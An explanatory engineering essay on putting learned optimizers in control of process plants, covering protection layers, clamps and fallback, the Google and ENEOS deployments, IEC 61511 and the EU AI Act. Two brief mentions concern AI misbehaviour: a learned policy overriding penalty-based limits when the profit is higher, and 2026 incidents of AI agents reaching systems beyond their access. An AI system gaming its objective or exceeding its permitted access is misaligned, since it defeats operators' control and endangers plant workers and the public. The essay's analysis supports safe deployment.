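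Near misses are better evidence than accidents of how often a protection layer fails, because they are recorded even when no disaster follows. The Kemeny Commission found that before Three Mile Island, relief valves of this kind had stuck open nine times at reactors from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The company did not tell its customers. Thirteen months before the accident, one of its senior engineers warned that operators needed more precise instructions, and the Commission thought that heeding him could have prevented the accident. Dividing the nine failures by the number of times the valves had opened would have given an estimate of how often they stuck. A process plant can do the same for its own trips and relief valves if it records how often they activate and how often they fail.

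The absence of learned optimizers from these accidents is also weak evidence that they are safe. Most of the accidents happened before plants used such software, and a small number of installations would probably run for years without a major accident even if they were much too dangerous. Showing with 95 percent confidence that ruptures occur less often than the example owner's limit of 0.00001 a year would take about 300,000 vessel-years under learned optimizers without a rupture, such as 30,000 vessels for ten years.

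### The reply that these systems were badly kept

A defender of the irrelevance argument can say that these accidents discredit neglected safety systems, not safety systems in general. The investigations give this considerable support. CSB found that cost-cutting, production pressure and a failure to invest had harmed safety at Texas City. At Buncefield, neither the site's managers nor the maintenance contractors dealt effectively with a gauge that kept sticking. The Buncefield Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* still calls for automatic protection, with high-integrity systems to keep liquid in the tank. CSB thinks that the federal process safety rules, had they covered the Givaudan site, should have led to a relief system of the right size.

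The reply is right that none of these cases shows a well-designed, well-maintained system failing often. But if CSB is right about Deepwater Horizon, better maintenance would not have dealt with the buckling mechanism there, which CSB calls "unrecognized".

Neglect is also easier to see after an accident. CSB's chair called Texas City "the inevitable result of a series of actions" by BP, and a later chair called Givaudan "a catastrophe waiting to happen". Yet many other units at the Texas City refinery also lacked up-to-date relief studies and did not explode that day. Investigators seldom examine comparable plants that had no accident, so it is hard to say whether upkeep at these sites was unusually bad.

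Federal agencies had already tried to make the Louisville plant safer. In 2003, a vessel with no relief device burst there and killed a worker. CSB recommended a procedure for evaluating hazards, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) obtained a court-approved agreement requiring safety improvements. The company hired consultants and wrote new policies, including one that required a design review before any change to the plant. CSB judged that its recommendations had been acceptably met and closed them in 2009, and EPA ended its enforcement in 2015. Six years later, the company installed the reactor that exploded, and the team that designed it did not know about the 2012 tests.

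An outsider who checked the plant's paperwork in 2016 would have found a hazard study, improved policies and no outstanding enforcement action. An owner who wants to rely on this reply therefore needs evidence about the equipment itself, such as the test data used to size each relief valve.

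## Limits placed on the optimizer itself

Even an owner with good evidence about every trip and relief valve needs to know how often the plant will need them. One way to control how often is to put fixed, non-learned limits between the optimizer and the plant. The optimizer proposes a set point or valve position, and a few lines of conventional logic limit how much of the proposal reaches the equipment. This logic can be as simple as a trip's, so engineers can check it just as thoroughly. It also acts earlier than a trip, because it blocks a bad move before the pressure changes.

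The limits have to be enforced outside the optimizer. Designers of learned controllers often write a limit into the training objective as a penalty, but the policy can then learn to exceed the limit when the extra profit outweighs the penalty. Limits enforced by the plant's own control system apply regardless of what the policy has learned.

### Clamps, ranges and speed limits

An output clamp keeps the optimizer's commands within a fixed range. On the example vessel, a clamp that stops the optimizer from opening the feed valve more than halfway limits the pressure rise to 2 bar per second instead of 4. This gives the trip the time it needs to act.

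However, the clamp restrains only the optimizer's commands, so a fault in the valve or control computer can still open the valve fully. Suppose the trip was designed on the assumption that the clamp works, every excursion would involve a fully open valve without the clamp, and the clamp fails one time in ten. Then 0.01 excursions a year are too fast for the trip to stop. If the relief valve fails one time in a hundred, ruptures occur 0.0001 times a year, ten times the tolerable rate. A mechanical stop on the valve, or a plate with a small hole fitted in the feed line, would limit the flow whatever the software did.

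Operators can also limit each set point to a range. If the vessel's hazard study considered 60 to 90 bar, using that range keeps the set point within what the team studied. Lowering the ceiling to 89.5 bar also holds demands from ordinary fluctuation to about 0.1 a year, provided the pressure's standard deviation stays at 2 bar. An optimizer that moves valves directly may change that standard deviation. If it rose to 3 bar, with the pressure still climbing through the set point ten times an hour, the same ceiling would allow about 190 demands a year. To get back to 0.1 a year, operators would have to lower the ceiling to about 84 bar.

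Ranges for single variables also miss dangerous combinations. At Kuraray, the right pressure ceiling depended on whether operators were heating the reactor and adding ethylene at the same time. Engineers can also write limits on combinations, but only on those that somebody has thought of. A rule against using steam while a vent fails to respond, for example, might have helped at Givaudan.

A speed limit caps how fast the optimizer may move a set point or valve. In the batch reactor discussed earlier, the optimizer could save 35 minutes on each batch by heating at 15°C a minute. A limit of 5°C a minute would still save 24 of those minutes and would leave the temperature trip a minute to spare.

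A limit on how fast the optimizer can change conditions cannot slow a reaction that heats itself, as the one at T2 did, or stop a slow drift. An optimizer limited to 1 bar an hour can raise the pressure by 24 bar in a day, so it also needs a fixed pressure range. A badly designed speed limit can do harm by slowing a corrective move, so the vessel's feed valve should open slowly but close as fast as it can.

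### Input checks and fallback

An input check compares each reading with physical limits, the instrument's recent readings and other instruments. Such a check could have flagged the frozen gauge at Buncefield. Input checks reduce the demands that faulty sensors place on the safety system. They cannot detect an error that all the instruments share, or a hazard that no instrument measures, such as the lead in Washington's pipes.

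Another check tests whether the training data covered the plant's current state. This helps with states the hazard study never considered, but the training data and the study don't cover the same states, and a state that is common in the records can still be dangerous. The check also makes mistakes. Suppose the optimizer acts once a minute and 0.1 percent of its steps fall outside familiar conditions. If the check catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, it raises about 500 correct flags and 5,250 false ones in a year. Operators who find that about nine flags in ten are false will be tempted to loosen the check or ignore it.

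When a check fails, control has to pass to a conventional controller or to the operators. This fallback limits how long a faulty optimizer can act, but only if the plant is still in a state that the substitute can manage. Simplex makes this condition exact. The transfer also disturbs the plant. An idle controller may hold an out-of-date output, which makes the valve jump when it takes over, so designers make the idle controller track the actual valve position. If control transfers fifty times a year and one transfer in 500 ends in a trip, the transfers alone add 0.1 demands a year, which doubles the vessel's demand rate.

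### What the builders of real optimizers did

The best-known early deployment cooled Google's data centers. Gamble and Gao's own account of it, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), describes how Google and its AI company DeepMind moved from a system that recommended actions to one that carried them out. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how possible actions would affect energy use, and the software chose the best action that satisfied its constraints.

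The builders list eight safety mechanisms. The software discards actions in which it has low confidence and checks the rest against constraints that the operators defined. The local control system then checks them against its own constraints. If the AI violates a constraint, the system gradually switches to a neutral state. Operators can return to the site's ordinary rules at any time. The double check protects against a software fault in the cloud, but a bad action would pass both checks if they used the same mistaken limit.

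Gamble and Gao also narrowed the range in which the optimizer could act, accepting smaller savings, and planned to widen it as the technology matured. They do not mention a separate safety system. A data center holds much less hazardous material than a chemical plant, so their account shows how to build such limits but gives little evidence of how well the limits would prevent a rupture.

A closer case is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene, a flammable raw material for synthetic rubber. A reinforcement-learning controller from Yokogawa sets two valves directly. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, described the project in a 2026 talk at Yokogawa's user conference. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports the talk in coverage sponsored by Yokogawa. Operators used to adjust the valves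 about every 15 minutes, because conventional control could not both keep the liquid level steady and recover enough waste heat.

The team trained the controller on a simulator, and engineers reviewed its behavior against plant data. Then, for six months, operators checked each recommendation and manually entered the ones they accepted. The controller began writing to the valves only after that, first for 35 days in early 2022 and then in routine production, where it has run for more than four years. Rule-based limits constrain it, the existing alarms and interlocks stay active, and operators can stop it.

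| | Google data centers, 2018 | ENEOS Materials column, since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | Operators' constraints, checked in the cloud and again on site | Rule-based limits |
| Trial before direct control | Recommendations that operators carried out | Simulator, then six months of recommendations |
| Fallback | On-site rules, automatic or chosen by an operator | Conventional control, chosen by an operator |
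| Separate safety system | Not mentioned | Existing interlocks and other safety functions |

So neither builder relied on a safety system alone, but the irrelevance argument did help persuade people at Yokkaichi to accept the controller. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023), Yokogawa vice president Hiroshi Tanoguchi says his company reassured the operators by "ensuring safety with existing interlocks and other safety functions". Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* quotes a plant staff member who had "no worries at all", partly because of the safety instrumentation and partly because they could stop the AI.

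During the 35 days, several operators phoned to ask whether they could stop the controller, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. They have since become comfortable with it. This is probably good for the column's efficiency, but their nervousness was also a safeguard, and nobody counts its loss in a layer of protection analysis.

The fallback at Yokkaichi is weaker than it sounds. The company chose this column because conventional control could not run it well, so stopping the AI returns operators to adjusting two valves by hand. After four years of AI control, some of them may never have done this routinely.

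Yokogawa (2022) claims that the 35-day test confirmed that reinforcement learning "can be safely applied in an actual plant". Even if no demand occurred in those 35 days, the test would show with 95 percent confidence only that the demand rate was below about 31 a year. Four years without a demand would lower that bound to 0.75 a year, still several times the example vessel's rate. Sakura reports four years without "model-related problems", which is encouraging but is not a count of trips. Yokogawa (2023) announced the controller's formal adoption after almost a year of operation, again based on its control performance.

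According to Electronic Design's *"Reinforcement Learning" Fuels the Rise of Adaptive Controllers* (2026), letting learning software drive valves and other actuators directly is rarely acceptable in safety-critical plants, and most installations combine the software with a conventional controller.

Before the Yokkaichi test began, Japanese authorities had already asked for safeguards beyond an automatic trip. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability* calls for an external mechanism that monitors and corrects the AI's output, an independent safety system, and human involvement in decisions. A companion document, the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), describes a second closed-loop design, by the oil company ENEOS and the AI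 company Preferred Networks. The design's requirements limit the output to the safe operating range and have the software warn when the plant is outside the conditions it trained on. They also set a target for how often that warning may fail to appear, which allows for errors in the check itself.

### How IEC 61511 treats the control layer

The process-industry standard treats a control system primarily as a possible cause of accidents, and it limits the credit an owner may claim for the system as protection. Kenexis, a process safety consultancy, explains the rules in a podcast by its president, Ed Marszal, who helps write the standard. An owner may claim a risk reduction of at most a factor of 10 for a protection layer in the control system. In any one scenario, the control system may appear at most twice, either as the cause and one protection layer, or as two protection layers when the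 cause lies elsewhere.

Functions in one control system usually share a processor. Marszal's fault tree calculations show that two such functions, even with separate sensors, circuit cards and valves, can together achieve a risk reduction of 100 but not 1,000. A standby computer does not remove this limit, because it takes over only when the system detects that the first one has failed.

These rules limit how much clamps and ranges can protect the example vessel. Suppose an unrestrained optimizer would push the pressure to the trip point once a year. A clamp in the control layer with the full credit of 10 reduces this to 0.1 times a year, the figure in the original design. If the optimizer would do it ten times a year, the clamp still leaves one demand a year, and ruptures are seven times as frequent as the owner will tolerate. The owner cannot close this gap with an operator alarm that runs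 on the same control system, because the optimizer and the clamp already take up both places the rules allow.

Marszal adds that a protection layer gets credit only if the owner documents it and tests it at suitable intervals. A clamp is easy to test. A technician isolates the valve, sends a command beyond the limit, and checks that the clamp cuts it back.

IEC 61511 also requires owners to compare the actual demand rate with the rate they assumed when they set each function's integrity level. At the vessel's assumed rate of 0.1 a year, two demands in the same year would occur by chance in about one year in 200. If a second trip occurs within twelve months of installing an optimizer, the owner should therefore switch the optimizer off and find out why the trips happened, even if both worked perfectly.

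### Reviewing a new or retrained optimizer

Plants use a procedure called management of change to review alterations before making them. The American process safety rule requires one for changes to process technology and equipment, but exempts like-for-like replacements. A retrained optimizer can easily pass for one of these. It runs on the same computer with the same inputs and outputs, and only the numbers in a file are different. Those numbers determine how it behaves, however, so the review has to ask what they might change:

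| Change | What may differ afterward | What the reviewers should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| First installation | Demand rate, and the range and speed of set points | The worst case assumed for each trip, and the limits that keep the optimizer within it |
| Retraining on newer data | Moves during rare upsets | A replay of recorded and simulated upsets, showing how close each model comes to the trip points |
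| New objective, such as a higher price for output | How hard the optimizer pushes against its limits | A demand estimate with set points held at those limits |
| Wider limits | Conditions covered by the hazard study | An updated hazard study and relief calculations |
| Modified plant, same model | Accuracy of the model | A comparison of its predictions with new plant data before it regains control |

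The last kind of change is easy to overlook because nobody has touched the optimizer. Tanoguchi writes that the Yokkaichi controller stayed in use after the company modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. He presents this as a sign of robustness, and it may well be, but a model that still performs well in normal running can respond badly to an upset if the modified plant reacts differently. According to Yokogawa's case study, which may describe a different shutdown, a new version of the model took over in April 2022. The plant modification and the new model version each call for a review.

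The reviewers should also ask who can change the limits, whether operators still practice running the plant without the optimizer, and whether the permitted bypass hours still suit the new demand rate. They also need a way to return to the previous model. The staff at Yokkaichi plan to return to the current model if its successor does not work, which is a sensible precaution as long as they notice the problem before it causes a trip.

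Frequent retraining makes a full review of every version impractical. Google's savings grew from 12 percent to about 30 percent in nine months as training data accumulated, and few plants would convene a hazard team for each step. An owner could instead review the limits thoroughly once and give each new model that operates within them a shorter check. That check must still estimate demands on the safety system, because the optimizer can change how much the pressure fluctuates and how much time it spends near the ceiling without exceeding the limits.

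### The joint guidance of December 2025

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) also advises against trusting the optimizer too far. Nine cybersecurity, intelligence and law enforcement agencies from seven countries, including the American cyber agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, wrote this voluntary guidance. It covers the computers that control physical equipment, such as those in power and water utilities.

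CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them, and advises owners to limit such control when no person is in the loop. This advice is in tension with deployments like Yokkaichi, where one aim was to free operators from moving two valves every 15 minutes. But CISA also suggests using safety thresholds and readings from alternative sensors to decide when a person should step in. A controller that calls for an operator when it reaches fixed limits would follow that part of the advice.

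The agencies are more specific about fallback. They want a mechanism that returns any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control, and thresholds for when to use it. They also say that connecting AI to a plant inevitably creates new ways for the whole system to fail, and that owners should add these to their functional safety procedures. For the example vessel, the new failures might include the optimizer freezing and holding its last set point, losing its connection halfway through a change, or restarting with hour-old data. An ordinary pressure controller can fail in similar ways, but the vessel's hazard study would have covered only that controller.

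CISA is firmer about large language models, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. It warns that people who depend on AI may fail to notice what the software misses and may lose the skills they need when it fails. The guidance offers no data for this. CISA advises owners to keep staff able to run the plant manually and to check the AI against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or their own senses.

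The agencies also recommend sending data out of the plant network to the AI instead of giving the AI standing access. That works for an AI that only gives advice, but an optimizer that writes set points needs a path back into the network, and the owner has to keep that path away from the safety system. In several incidents in 2026, including the one OpenAI describes in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, AI agents reached systems they were not meant to reach, so an owner should not assume that a safety system is separate from an agent with network access. This is much less of a problem with a controller that can only send two numbers to two valves.

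### The EU AI Act's "safety component" test

The EU AI Act applies its main requirements, such as risk management and technical documentation, to "high-risk" AI. Whether a system is high-risk can depend on whether it is a safety component, a question close to the one behind the irrelevance argument. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (Sovrano and Masetti, 2022) quotes the original proposal, which included AI "intended to be used as safety components" in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act adopted in 2024 keeps these sectors and adds critical digital infrastructure.

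Chemical plants are not among the listed sectors, so an optimizer running a column like the one at Yokkaichi would not qualify this way. It could qualify another way, for example if the software were a safety component of pressure equipment that needs outside certification under EU product law. A gas or water utility's optimizer is in a listed sector, so whether it qualifies depends on what counts as a safety component.

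The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a safety component as one that fulfills a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. An optimizer behind an independent safety system does not meet the first condition, but it can meet the second. For example, an optimizer that changed a city's water chemistry and released lead from its pipes would endanger people without ever causing a trip. Its owner would argue that a malfunction endangers nobody because the trips will stop any excursion, but that argument has the same gaps in law as in engineering.

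The Act's introductory text, however, favors the owner. It describes the safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function, such as systems that monitor water pressure. An optimizer that chooses pump speeds to save electricity does not directly protect anything. On this reading, most optimizers behind independent safety systems probably fall outside the high-risk category because their purpose is not protective. This classification depends little on how much harm they could cause, so it is poor evidence that they are safe.

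Owners have some time to settle the question. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. The Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines with practical examples of what is and is not high-risk, and owners should check those before relying on the introductory text.

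An optimizer can also move into the high-risk category when its owner gives it a safety function. For example, a gas utility might count its optimizer's flag for unfamiliar conditions as a protection layer so that it can test a trip less often. This removes the strongest reason for leaving the optimizer outside the category. Sovrano and Masetti point out that IEC 61508 also recommends against AI in safety functions at SIL 2 and above, partly because AI's behavior is hard to predict and verify. A utility that wants to keep its optimizer out of both sets of rules should leave the protective checks to conventional logic.
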